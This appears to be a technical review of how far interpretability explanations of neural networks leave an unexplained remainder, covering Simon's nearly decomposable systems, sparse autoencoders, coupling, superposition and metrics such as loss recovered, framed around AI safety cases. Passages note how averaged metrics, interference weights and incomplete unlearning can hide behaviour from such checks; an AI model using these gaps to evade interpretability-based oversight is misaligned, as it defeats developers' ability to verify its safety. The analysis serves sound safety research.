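# Bounding the unexplained remainder in nearly decomposable neural networks

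## Nearly decomposable systems and the problem of the remainder

In a nearly decomposable system, interactions within each part are strong, and interactions between parts are weak but not negligible. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, developed the idea in the early 1960s. It helps explain how people can understand complicated things by studying the parts one at a time and treating the interactions between them as a small correction.

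Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained neural networks produce their outputs, proceed in much the same way. They divide a network into parts, find out what each part does, and describe the whole in terms of the parts. In practice, any description simple enough to be useful omits some of the interactions between the parts and some computation that none of the listed parts performs. These omissions make up the remainder.

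An unexplained remainder of a few per cent can be acceptable in a scientific paper. It is more of a problem for someone who wants to use the description to argue that an AI system is safe, because the harmful behaviour may be part of that remainder. Bounding the remainder means establishing a limit on how large it can be, or on how much it can change what the network does.

### Simon's building

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, imagined a building whose outside walls let no heat through. Thick inner walls that insulate well, but not perfectly, separate the rooms, and thin partitions that insulate poorly divide each room into cubicles. At the start, temperatures differ from cubicle to cubicle all over the building. Several hours later, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, though one room may still be much warmer than another. After several days,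 the whole building is at almost the same temperature.

The heat flows can be written as a table of numbers, or matrix, in which rᵢⱼ is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j for each degree of difference between them. This rate is zero if the two cubicles share no wall, large if a partition separates them, and small if the wall of a room does. If the cubicles are listed room by room, all the large numbers fall inside square blocks along the diagonal, one block per room. Simon's drawing has eight cubicles in rooms of three, two and three, so 22 of the 64 entries lie inside blocks and 42 outside. Every entry outside the blocks is zero or small, and Simon wrote ε for the upper limit on them. He called a matrix of this shape nearly decomposable. If ε were exactly zero, the rooms would be separate systems and one could study each on its own.

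Simon summed up the theory in two propositions:

- In the short run, each part behaves approximately independently of the other parts.
- In the long run, each part depends on the others only in an aggregate way.

In the building, each room first settles at its own average temperature, almost independently of the others. After that, one temperature per room is enough to describe the building, because neighbouring rooms affect each other only through their averages. Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, had proved the general result that a nearly decomposable system can be approximated by a set of independent subsystems together with a smaller system that has one variable for each of them. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, later worked out how the accuracy of this approximation depends on ε.

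Weak coupling can have large effects over time. Suppose there are only two rooms, one at 30 degrees and the other at 10, and heat passes between them at a rate of 0.01 per hour, against 1 per hour between neighbouring cubicles. The difference between the rooms then shrinks in proportion to e^(−0.02t), where t is the time in hours, and a difference between two cubicles in the same room shrinks in proportion to e^(−2t). After three hours, a 20-degree gap between cubicles is down to a twentieth of a degree, while the gap between the rooms is still almost 19 degrees, so the rooms look independent. After a hundred hours, the gap between the rooms is under 3 degrees, and both are approaching 20. A coupling a hundred times weaker than the one inside the rooms has changed the temperature of each by more than 8 degrees. So ε alone is a poor guide to the size of the effects, which also depends on how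 long the system runs and whether the effects accumulate or fade.

Simon remarked that only a vanishingly small fraction of conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, and that the fraction depends on how small ε must be. He still thought the property was common in nature, because complex systems that grow out of stable sub-assemblies have time to evolve, while most others do not. Later writers treat near-decomposability as a matter of degree. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012) describes a continuum from fully decomposable systems to integrated ones that resist any division. Yang (2025), in *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture*, points out that the interaction matrices of real complex systems usually lack a clear block structure, and proposes sorting the interactions by order of magnitude and then looking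 for blocks at each level.

Simon also raised the possibility that the world looks nearly decomposable because the aspects that lack this structure "elude our understanding and observation". Interpretability researchers who find clean, separable parts in a network must consider the same possibility, because their methods are designed to find such parts.

### What a network is made of

A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The operations are arranged in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them according to its weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on a new list. The list a layer produces for a particular input is its activation, which can be treated as a vector x with d entries. A neuron is a single unit in a layer. During training, an algorithm repeatedly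 adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a score of how badly the network does on its examples. A language model's task is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Nobody writes the weights by hand or decides in advance what the network's parts will be.

Most current language models are transformers, in which the layers communicate through a shared vector called the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. Simon found that national economies were nearly decomposable except for household consumption, which has strong links to almost every industry, and he had to loosen his definition to make room for it. The residual stream links a transformer's layers in a similar way, but it is part of the basic design rather than an exception.

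Neurons are the obvious candidates for parts, but many activate on several unrelated inputs, which for years discouraged researchers from using them. Shone and Dunlap (2026) write in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that most current tools rely instead on learned features, on directions in the residual stream, or on separate models that describe activations in ordinary language. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that its strength is how far the activation extends in that direction.

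The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a widely used tool for finding features. It is a separate model that learns to rebuild a network's activations out of a few entries from a large dictionary. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the general form, which in slightly simplified notation is:

h = σ(W₁(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W₂h + b

Here x is the original activation and h is a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. The SAE learns W₁, W₂, b and c. The function σ keeps h sparse; in one common version it keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The columns of W₂ are the dictionary, one direction per feature, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Training reduces the squared distance between x and x̂, and some versions also penalize the number of active features. The remaining difference, x − x̂, is the reconstruction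 error.

Researchers test what a part does by ablation, which means removing it or overwriting its value and observing what changes. Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off and found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. A single ablation that leaves the output unchanged is therefore ambiguous, because the part may be idle or other parts may be doing the same job.

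### Coupling and unexplained computation

For any input u, let f(u) be the network's actual output and g(u) the output that one would calculate from the explanation alone. Then

f(u) = g(u) + r(u)

where r(u) is the effect of the remainder on the output. This is true by definition, since r is simply whatever makes the two sides equal. All the work lies in saying how big r can be.

A bound on the remainder r is useful only when the explanation it accompanies is simple enough for somebody to check. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) observes that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is already perfectly accurate. That description leaves no remainder, but it doesn't help because it is as complicated as the network. The paper's method, which splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, therefore also tries to use as few components as possible.

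Coupling is the influence of one known part on another that separate descriptions of the parts leave out. For example, a network might store two features, A and B, as directions of length 1 that are nearly at right angles, with an overlap of 0.1. If A has strength 5 on some input and B is absent, a later layer that measures B along its direction will still get 0.5. Both features are known, and both may be correctly described, but neither description accounts for the 0.5.

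Overlaps like this are common because networks pack more features into a layer than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer transformer to study the consequences. They call a link between two interpretable components an interference weight when it runs through the residual stream and is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Anthropic researchers had earlier noticed that many links between features in a far larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, went unused across millions of tokens because the linked features were never active together. This is reassuring about ordinary text, but it does not show what happens on text written to activate both features.

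Small couplings can also add up. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a running thread of research notes, describes a hypothetical language model with a thousand animal features (elephant, parrot and so on) squeezed into a space of fifty attributes such as size and furriness. If a researcher describes this model in terms of animals, a mechanism that depends on size will appear to have a thousand small connections, one to each animal, that are significant together. If ε limits each connection to 0.01 and every animal feature has strength 1, the total can reach 10. On ordinary inputs the total stays far below that because only a few animals are active at once, but a limit meant to hold on every input needs a justification for assuming this.

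Simon's case is simpler because the heat-flow coefficients in his building are fixed. In a neural network, the influence of one part on another changes with the input, so ε has to be a maximum over inputs as well as over pairs of parts.

The other kind of remainder is computation that the explanation assigns to no part. Suppose an activation consists of 4 units of "French text" and 1 unit of "a date in the past", and the SAE's dictionary has an entry for French but none for dates. The SAE reconstructs the 4 units of French and leaves the 1 unit of date in the reconstruction error. Later layers of the real network still receive that unit and may use it to compute whether a deadline has passed, but an explanation written in terms of the dictionary will omit this computation.

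Engels and colleagues report that a linear function of the activation predicts about half of the error vector, so reconstruction error has too much structure to be mostly random noise.

In Simon's building, the remainder consists only of coupling, because every cubicle is on the plan. Unexplained computation would be like a heater in a cupboard that the architect forgot to draw. Measuring the walls would give no information about the heater, however careful the measurements and however small ε turned out to be. Similarly, showing that all the known features barely affect each other bounds only the part of the remainder that comes from coupling.

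### Why a safety argument needs a bound

A safety argument, or safety case, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk in a stated use is below a stated level. Interpretability could contribute claims of the form "the parts of this network that we understand do not produce behaviour X". But the people relying on the system are exposed to the whole network, so the claim has to hold for all of it.

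A fact about the explained part carries over to the whole network if the remainder's effect is small enough. Suppose a score measures how close an output comes to the forbidden behaviour, and an output is acceptable while its score stays under a threshold. If the explained part alone keeps the score at least a margin m below the threshold on every input in the stated use, and the remainder can never raise the score by m or more, then the whole network is acceptable. Without a limit on how much the remainder can raise the score, the fact about the explained part implies nothing about the network.

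"95% explained" does not supply that limit, partly because its meaning depends on what is being measured. If an SAE accounts for 95% of the variance in a layer's activations, the typical error vector is still about 22% as long as the activation (the square root of 0.05, with both measured from the average activation). Other scores make the explanation look even better. A comment in Bushnaq's thread gives the example of "loss recovered", which compares the damage from replacing an activation with the SAE's version to the damage from deleting it. If the original model has a loss of 2, the model with the SAE a loss of 3, and the model with the activation deleted a loss of 13, the SAE has recovered 10 of the 11 points, or about 91%, even though an increase from 2 to 3 severely reduces a language model's ability.

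Another comment in the thread goes further, suggesting that destroying 95% of the circuits in GPT-4 might leave its output much the same on most text, because the surviving 5% could be enough for the most common predictions. Nobody in the thread tested this conjecture. If it is even roughly right, an explanation could closely match a model's everyday output while covering only a small fraction of its circuits. The remainder would then contain nearly everything the model does on rare and difficult inputs, which are the inputs a safety argument is mostly about.

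The underlying problem is that these percentages are averages. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, wrote that safety researchers would like to make claims such as "a model will never lie", whereas machine learning normally deals in expected values over a distribution. An average-case estimate describes how the remainder behaves on inputs drawn from a stated distribution, while a worst-case bound holds whatever the remainder does within its measured size. The two can differ greatly. A remainder that adds 10 to the score on one input in a thousand and nothing on the rest has an average effect of 0.01. That is a hundred times smaller than a margin m of 1, but the system still fails on one input in a thousand, and an adversary who learns which input that is can use it every time.

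Olah tentatively hoped to eliminate the remainder. With a complete set of features, one might go through them all and so cover everything the model can do. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that the strong versions of the assumptions behind this strategy are probably untrue. The large laboratories no longer rely on achieving completeness either. Smith and colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediately practical problems. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar shift towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Anyone who writes a safety argument now has to allow for a remainder, although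 neither decision shows that a complete account is impossible.

There are three main ways to bound the remainder. A proof uses the network's weights and a stated set of inputs to derive a limit that the remainder cannot exceed on any of those inputs, though the limit may be vacuous, meaning true but too loose to exclude anything of interest. Adversarial search looks for the inputs or internal states on which the remainder does the most damage. If it finds no serious damage, the strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the search was. Sampling runs the network on inputs drawn from a distribution and estimates how often, and how badly, the remainder changes the result. This gives an average-case estimate for that distribution but little information about inputs too rare to appear in the sample.

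## Dividing a network into parts and measuring the coupling between them

To bound the remainder, a researcher first has to decide what counts as a part of the network. Simon could identify the rooms of his building from the architect's plan, but a trained network doesn't come with a list of parts. The choice of parts affects both how easy they are to describe and how much they influence each other.

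### Candidates for the parts

A transformer layer has two blocks. The attention block consists of attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block processes each token separately, and researchers call its hidden units the neurons of a language model.

Heads and neurons are part of the architecture, so we don't need to train a second model to find them, and together they cover almost all of the network. Heads are convenient because there are few of them, but each one does a lot. Turner and colleagues trained a small transformer with 1,024 neurons and only four heads, and they suspect that the heads do several unrelated things.

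A cluster is a group of neurons with strong connections to each other and weak connections to the rest. Clusters are the closest equivalent to Simon's rooms, and a dozen clusters have far fewer couplings to bound than a hundred thousand neurons. However, a cluster of several hundred neurons may have no function that anyone can describe.

Many learned features, such as the dictionary entries of an SAE, match something with a name, and a layer can have many more features than neurons. But learned features only approximate the network's activations, which leaves a reconstruction error. Parameter decomposition, which the interpretability company Goodfire is developing, divides the network's weights into components that may span several neurons, heads or layers.

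### Neurons as units

The old objection to using neurons as the parts of a network was that many of them activate on unrelated inputs. Several groups weakened this objection in 2026, partly by looking at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that activates on a question about password-cracking software and on another about the fourth Gospel. The answers are John the Ripper and John, and the neuron adds the token "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

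In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, small sets of units that suffice for one behaviour. Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The parents". Earlier work had compared SAE features with the MLP's outputs, in which the block's last matrix has mixed the neurons' values. Using the neurons' values before that matrix made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. With a better method of scoring each neuron's importance, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, so the neuron circuits were as small as the SAE ones.

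In October 2026, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and warns that the figure depends on the threshold for counting weak activations and on what qualifies as "one thing".

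In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that runs only a few of its many sub-networks, the experts, on each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. The team also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. A simulation based on the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron, counting only its strong activations. The other 27% belongs to the unexplained remainder, even though the neuron is listed and described.

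It is less clear how far the sparsity result generalizes. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token. The share falls as models grow, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number matters more than the share to someone checking an explanation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that chosen neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though they steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

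Clean neurons, which each have one obvious function, make the parts easier to describe, but they are not evidence of weak coupling, because each can still take input from thousands of others. Inspecting the couplings one by one is also impractical, since 286,000 neurons form about 41 billion pairs.

### Coupling in the weights

The cheapest way to measure coupling is to look only at the weights. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a graph in which each neuron is a point and each connection has a strength equal to the absolute value of its weight. An algorithm then divides the neurons into k clusters X₁, …, Xₖ and scores the division by its normalized cut, or n-cut:

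n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the connections that leave cluster i. The volume, vol(Xᵢ), is the total strength of its neurons' connections, counting each connection inside the cluster twice, once from each end. Each term is therefore the share of a cluster's connection strength that leads outside. Filan and colleagues used 12 clusters, so the score runs from 0, when no connections run between clusters, to 12, when all of them do.

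Their simplest networks had n-cuts of 10.2 to 10.4 before training, so about 86% of a typical cluster's connection strength led outside it. Nearly all of these networks were more clusterable after training. To test whether this was just a side effect of having a few large weights and many small ones, the team shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the shuffled copies. Image classifiers trained on the large ImageNet collection were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. Medium-sized networks trained on a smaller collection usually weren't, except under certain combinations of dropout (switching off random neurons during training) and pruning (deleting small weights).

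These results show that training produces some modular structure, and the group's preceding paper was titled *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020). But a safety argument needs the coupling to be small in absolute terms, not just smaller than in a shuffled copy. The n-cut can also be low when an important link connects two clusters. If each cluster has a total connection strength of 1,000, a single link of strength 5 between them adds only 0.01 to the n-cut, however important the link is. A few near-zero scores were artefacts of the algorithm splitting off tiny, almost disconnected groups of neurons, and Filan and colleagues retrained those networks.

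### Coupling in behaviour

A functional test measures what one part does to another while the network runs. For an input u, let aᵢ(u) be the activation of part i, and let aᵢ(u; j off) be its activation when the researcher ablates part j. Then

cᵢⱼ(u) = |aᵢ(u) − aᵢ(u; j off)|

is the coupling from j to i on that input, and εᵢⱼ is the largest value of cᵢⱼ(u) over all the inputs in the stated use. Nobody can try all of them, and the largest value in a sample can only underestimate the true maximum.

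The result also depends on how a part is turned off. Setting a part to zero may put the network into a state it never enters in normal use, so Arora and colleagues mainly used mean ablation, which replaces the part's activation with its average over a dataset. Ablating part j also changes everything downstream of it, so cᵢⱼ includes influence that travels through other parts. Measuring only the direct effect requires holding the parts in between at their original values. The two measurements can differ a lot because indirect effects may grow or shrink as they pass through the layers.

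Running the network again for every pair is slow, so researchers often use gradients, which estimate how much a small change in one activation would alter another value. Arora and colleagues computed links between individual neurons this way. These estimates assume that effects stay proportional to the size of the change, which can be badly wrong for a neuron just below the level at which it switches on.

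Ablation can also test a whole group at once. Arora and colleagues ablated everything outside a circuit and calculated its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (whole model − everything ablated)

Each term is the average lead of the correct verb over the incorrect one. If the lead is 4 points for the whole model, 3.8 for the circuit alone and 0 for the fully ablated model, the faithfulness is 0.95. This doesn't directly measure the remainder, because the leads are averaged before the division and errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose the ablated units lower the lead by 2 points on half the sentences and raise it by 2 on the other half. The circuit would then get a perfect score of 1 while being wrong by 2 points on every sentence.

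*Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) also takes a functional approach, grouping units by how similar they are. It searches for the division with the highest modularity, a score that compares the similarity inside groups with what random connections would produce. The resulting groups may be easy to describe, but units can be similar without influencing each other. Two unconnected neurons may respond identically because both receive input from the same earlier neuron.

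### Where weights and behaviour disagree

The effect of a connection is roughly its weight multiplied by the activation it carries. A weight of 2 on an activation of zero has no effect, and a weight of 0.01 on an activation of 500 has an effect of 5. In many networks, multiplying all the weights into a neuron by ten and dividing all the weights out of it by ten changes the weight graph but not the network's outputs. Filan and colleagues normalized the weights when they trained networks to be clusterable, so that this kind of rescaling would not affect the score.

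In one of their experiments, the two kinds of evidence gave different results. They trained networks on pairs of digits placed side by side. In one version both digits were the same, and in the other the network had to add two unrelated digits and give the last digit of the sum. Processing the two halves separately helps with the second task. The networks trained on it stood out more from their shuffled copies, but their n-cut was no lower than that of the networks trained on matching digits.

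Turner and colleagues found sharper disagreements by writing out every direct link between the tokens, positions, features and outputs of their small transformer. They call these links virtual weights because each is a product of several of the model's matrices. The model has 2.9 million parameters and about 331 million virtual weights. They estimated each virtual weight's effectiveness, which is how much the model's predictions change without it, averaged over about 537 million tokens. For a sample of the virtual weights, they also measured helpfulness, which is whether the loss rises or falls when the weight is removed.

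The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to the model's output favours the continuation "utions". In the training set "utions" never follows "IN", so any effect this weight has is harmful. Its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from the same token, because other paths outweigh it. Similarly, a feature that is active on line breaks in computer code has its largest positive weights from the token's position in the text, but position has little net effect on the feature. It reaches the feature by two routes, one direct and one through attention, and their contributions almost cancel. Adding up absolute weights would give a valid bound on the coupling, but one that is much too large. Relying on the cancellation would give a tighter bound, but would require showing that the two routes cancel on every input.

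### Interference weights

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* why keeping large weights and discarding small ones doesn't separate the real mechanism from accidents. Superposition makes features overlap, and the overlaps create interference weights, which are connections that training never selected for.

The team wrote a table of connections among 128 features, then built a toy network that had to imitate it while passing the features through only 16 dimensions. They therefore knew which connections were supposed to be there. In the trained network, the sizes of the real and accidental connections overlapped, so no size threshold could keep all the real ones and exclude all the accidental ones.

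Simon's structure is hard to find by sorting interactions by size. Yang's sorting by order of magnitude, for example, needs gaps between the levels. The virtual weights from "IN" roughly follow a bell curve, and the median is about a third of the largest. Effectiveness spans ten orders of magnitude, but it varies continuously, with no natural place to separate levels.

Two tests distinguish real connections from accidental ones better than size does. In one of the simpler toy models, Olah and colleagues trained a second copy from a different random start. The real connections were clearly positive in both copies, while the accidental ones were unrelated between copies. They could also remove each connection in turn and see whether the loss got worse. Neither test scales well, because a dictionary of ten million features has 100 trillion possible connections, and Olah and colleagues worry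 that large models will eventually need billions of features.

Researchers disagree about whether a safety argument may ignore interference weights. Olah and colleagues think it quite likely that these weights matter much less for alignment than real weights do, though they aren't fully convinced and say the claim needs serious scrutiny. The case for ignoring them is that training didn't select them, so they are unlikely to implement a plan. Turner and colleagues' results partly support this: within every family of weights, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. But effectiveness is an average over ordinary text. Interference weights are one suspected cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network fail, and an attacker could exploit a connection whether or not training selected it. A worst-case bound therefore has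 to include interference weights at full size, even though an average-case estimate can reasonably make only a small allowance for them.

### Many small couplings

Suppose a network has 1,000 parts and no part changes another by more than 0.001. If all the influences on one part have the same sign, they can add up to 999 × 0.001, or about 1. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the typical total is at most √999 × 0.001, or about 0.03. The same bound on each pair therefore allows totals that differ by a factor of about thirty.

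A worst-case bound must therefore use the sum of the absolute couplings into each part, unless someone can prove that their signs will never all agree. On ordinary text, the signs often seem to behave almost as if they were random. Turner and colleagues deleted the least effective 70% of their virtual weights, about 230 million of them, and the loss rose by only about 0.01 from around 3.3. That result is also an average, so it is little guide to text that someone has written to make the signs agree.

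For features that share a layer, geometry puts a floor under the total. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, set out the standard argument. Let there be d features, each with a direction wᵢ of length 1, in a layer of m dimensions, where d is larger than m. (Here m counts dimensions and has nothing to do with the safety margin.) If feature j has strength fⱼ, the activation is the sum of all the fⱼwⱼ. Measuring it along wᵢ gives

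fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ, summed over all j other than i.

The first term is the signal. The sum is crosstalk, which comes from the other features, and its size depends on the overlaps wᵢ·wⱼ.

Now put all the overlaps into a d-by-d table G, including the overlap of each direction with itself, which is 1. The entries on the diagonal add up to d, and this is also the sum of G's eigenvalues. Since the directions live in m dimensions, at most m of the eigenvalues are nonzero. The squares of all the entries in G add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues. That sum is smallest when the total d is spread evenly over m eigenvalues of d/m each, which gives m × (d/m)² = d²/m. Subtracting the d ones on the diagonal leaves

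Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)² ≥ d²/m − d = d(d − m)/m, summed over all i ≠ j.

With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the minimum total squared overlap is 10,000 × 9,000 / 1,000 = 90,000, or 9 per feature. Divided among the 9,999 other features, that is about 0.0009 each, so the typical overlap is only 0.03. Training can't reduce the total much, because randomly chosen directions already have squared overlaps of about 10 per feature, close to the minimum of 9.

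How much noise this produces depends on how many features are active at once. If the others each have strength 1 and overlap the measured feature by 0.03, the crosstalk is as follows:

| Other active features | Typical noise, signs random | Noise if all overlaps push the same way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 0.21 | 1.5 |
| 500 | 0.67 | 15 |

With 50 others active, the typical noise is √(50 × 0.0009), or 0.21, against a signal of 1. If the noise follows a bell curve, it exceeds 0.5 for a little under 1% of the features, so around 90 of the nearly 10,000 inactive ones would appear to be at least half on. If the 50 overlaps all have the same sign, the noise is larger than the signal.

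The worst case is much more restrictive. Shi and colleagues note that if no overlap exceeds μ and at most k features are active with strengths between −1 and 1, the crosstalk cannot exceed kμ. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, μ is at least 0.03, so this bound can guarantee crosstalk below 0.5 for at most 16 active features. With random directions, the largest overlap among the 50 million pairs would be around 0.18, and the guarantee would cover at most two active features.

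Real networks can do better than these figures suggest, because the calculation assumes that later layers only measure each feature along its own direction. When all the features vary independently, choosing better measuring directions can reduce the total squared error in the example from 90,000 to 9,000, though even that recovers only a tenth of the variation in the features. A nonlinear step helps more when few features are active. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. Each pair has an overlap of −0.5, so one active feature produces negative crosstalk in the other two, and a function that sets negative values to zero removes it. If all three are equally active, however, their directions sum to zero, which leaves the layer in the same state as if all three were absent, and no later computation can tell the two cases apart.

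So the floor of d(d − m)/m limits the geometry of the features and the accuracy of one simple way of reading them. Shi and colleagues caution that it does not directly bound the error of a nonlinear readout or the damage to the network's output. In a safety argument, it is mainly useful as a check on overly optimistic claims, such as treating a typical overlap of 0.03 as conclusive without accounting for the number of features.

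### Training for weaker coupling

Developers can also train a network to have less coupling between its parts. Filan and colleagues tried two methods. The first adds a penalty during training, based on quantities that are small when a graph is easy to divide. In small networks that classify digits, this made the weights more clusterable with little loss of accuracy. The second changes the weights only before training starts. It randomly gives each neuron one of several labels, weakens the connections between neurons with different labels, and strengthens the rest to keep the average strength the same.

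Weight-sparse transformers go further and keep most weights at exactly zero. This makes them easier to read and can also lower the worst-case total influence on a neuron. If 20 parts influence a neuron by 0.01 each and the rest not at all, the worst-case total is 0.2, whereas a thousand influences of 0.001 could add up to 1. According to Turner and colleagues, Gao and colleagues trained such transformers and found that sparser models were easier to interpret but less capable, and that the trade-off improved as the models got larger. Turner and colleagues also cite Drori, who repeated the set-up and found that the small, readable circuits extracted from such models can misrepresent what the models compute. Functional tests are therefore still needed when weights are sparse.

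Gradient routing is a training method intended to confine a capability to a region of the network chosen in advance. In ordinary training, every example can adjust every weight, but with gradient routing, examples on a particular subject, such as virology, adjust only the chosen region. The developer can later ablate that region, which should remove the knowledge. Any knowledge of the subject that remains in the rest of the network is leakage, a form of coupling between the region and its surroundings. Leakage can be measured by comparing the ablated network with one that never saw the subject. If the ablated network answers 30% of virology questions correctly and the other answers 27%, leakage accounts for at least 3 percentage points.

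The measured leakage is a lower bound because a test score may miss knowledge that the network still has but doesn't use. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap examined public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity material. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A fair test of leakage therefore has to include a serious attempt to restore the capability, for instance by briefly retraining the ablated network on the subject and comparing its learning speed with that of a network that has never been trained on it.

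## Measuring what an explanation leaves out

Besides coupling, the remainder consists of computation that none of the listed parts performs. Researchers have tried to quantify this computation by measuring how much of an activation is missing from its reconstruction, how much worse the network performs without the missing piece, and how much of the influence inside the network bypasses the known features. They have also counted the prompts they could explain. Shi and colleagues warn that these figures have different denominators, so "20% unexplained" on one scale does not imply any particular figure on another.

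### Unexplained variance

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the reconstruction error with the original activation:

FVU = Var(x − x̂) / Var(x)

Here Var is the sum of the variances of the vector's entries. An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction follows the activation perfectly, and always guessing the average activation gives an FVU of 1.

Some papers report the normalized mean squared error instead, which divides the average squared length of the error by the average squared length of the activation, without first subtracting the mean activation. The two can differ a lot. Suppose the mean activation has a squared length of 9 and the variance around it is 1. An error with mean zero and variance 0.3 then gives an FVU of 0.30 but a normalized error of only 0.03.

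Both figures also depend on the text used. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained SAEs on chat conversations with the model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. At layer 21, an SAE trained only on assistant turns had a normalized error of 0.088 on assistant turns and 0.272 on user turns. Training on both roles reduced the error on user turns to 0.101. Quoting only the 0.088 in a safety argument would understate the error by about a factor of three on user turns, which an attacker can write.

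The dependence on text can also be useful. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for two Gemma 2 models on about 195,000 medical questions. These explained 15–20% more variance than general-purpose SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection. If a system will answer only medical questions, a specialized SAE may leave a smaller remainder, but the safety argument must then show that no other text reaches the system.

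A low FVU doesn't show that the SAE has found the network's own features. In an experiment described by Shi and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, then trained SAEs with 3,200 dictionary entries on them. Two common SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a dictionary entry pointing roughly the same way (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). Another design recovered nearly all the directions in the same setting. Researchers can't make this comparison on a real network because they don't know its true directions.

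### Loss recovered and compute recovered

Another approach is to put the reconstruction into the network in place of the real activation and see how much the loss rises. Loss recovered puts this rise on a scale from 0 to 1:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_original) / (L_ablated − L_original)

L_SAE is the loss with the reconstruction, and L_ablated is the loss after ablating the activation. The SAE in the earlier example, with losses of 2, 3 and 13, scored 91% when the activation was deleted. If replacing the activation with its average raises the loss only to 7, the same SAE scores 1 − 1/5, or 80%. According to Shi and colleagues, both kinds of ablation are in use, and scores based on different kinds are not comparable. An ablation that raises the loss more gives every SAE a higher score, so a paper should report all three losses as well as the percentage.

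Dictionaries can also differ in what they contain without the difference showing in loss recovered. Karvonen and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, trained SAEs on models that play board games, where the researchers know exactly what is on the board. Dictionaries with 8,192 entries captured more facts about the board than dictionaries with 4,096, although the standard scores didn't distinguish them. The best chess dictionaries scored 0.48 on a test of how well single features identify facts about the board. Simple linear classifiers trained on the same activations scored 0.98, so the dictionaries missed much of the information in the activations.

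Compute recovered converts a model's loss into the amount of training compute that would produce it, using a scaling law, an empirical curve that relates loss to training compute. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

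These curves are shallow, so a small rise in loss corresponds to a large reduction in compute. If loss is proportional to compute^(−0.05), for example, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has a loss about 12% higher, say 2.24 instead of 2. If deleting the activation raises the loss from 2 to 13, an SAE that raises it to 2.24 would recover 1 − 0.24/11, or 98%, of the loss but only 10% of the compute.

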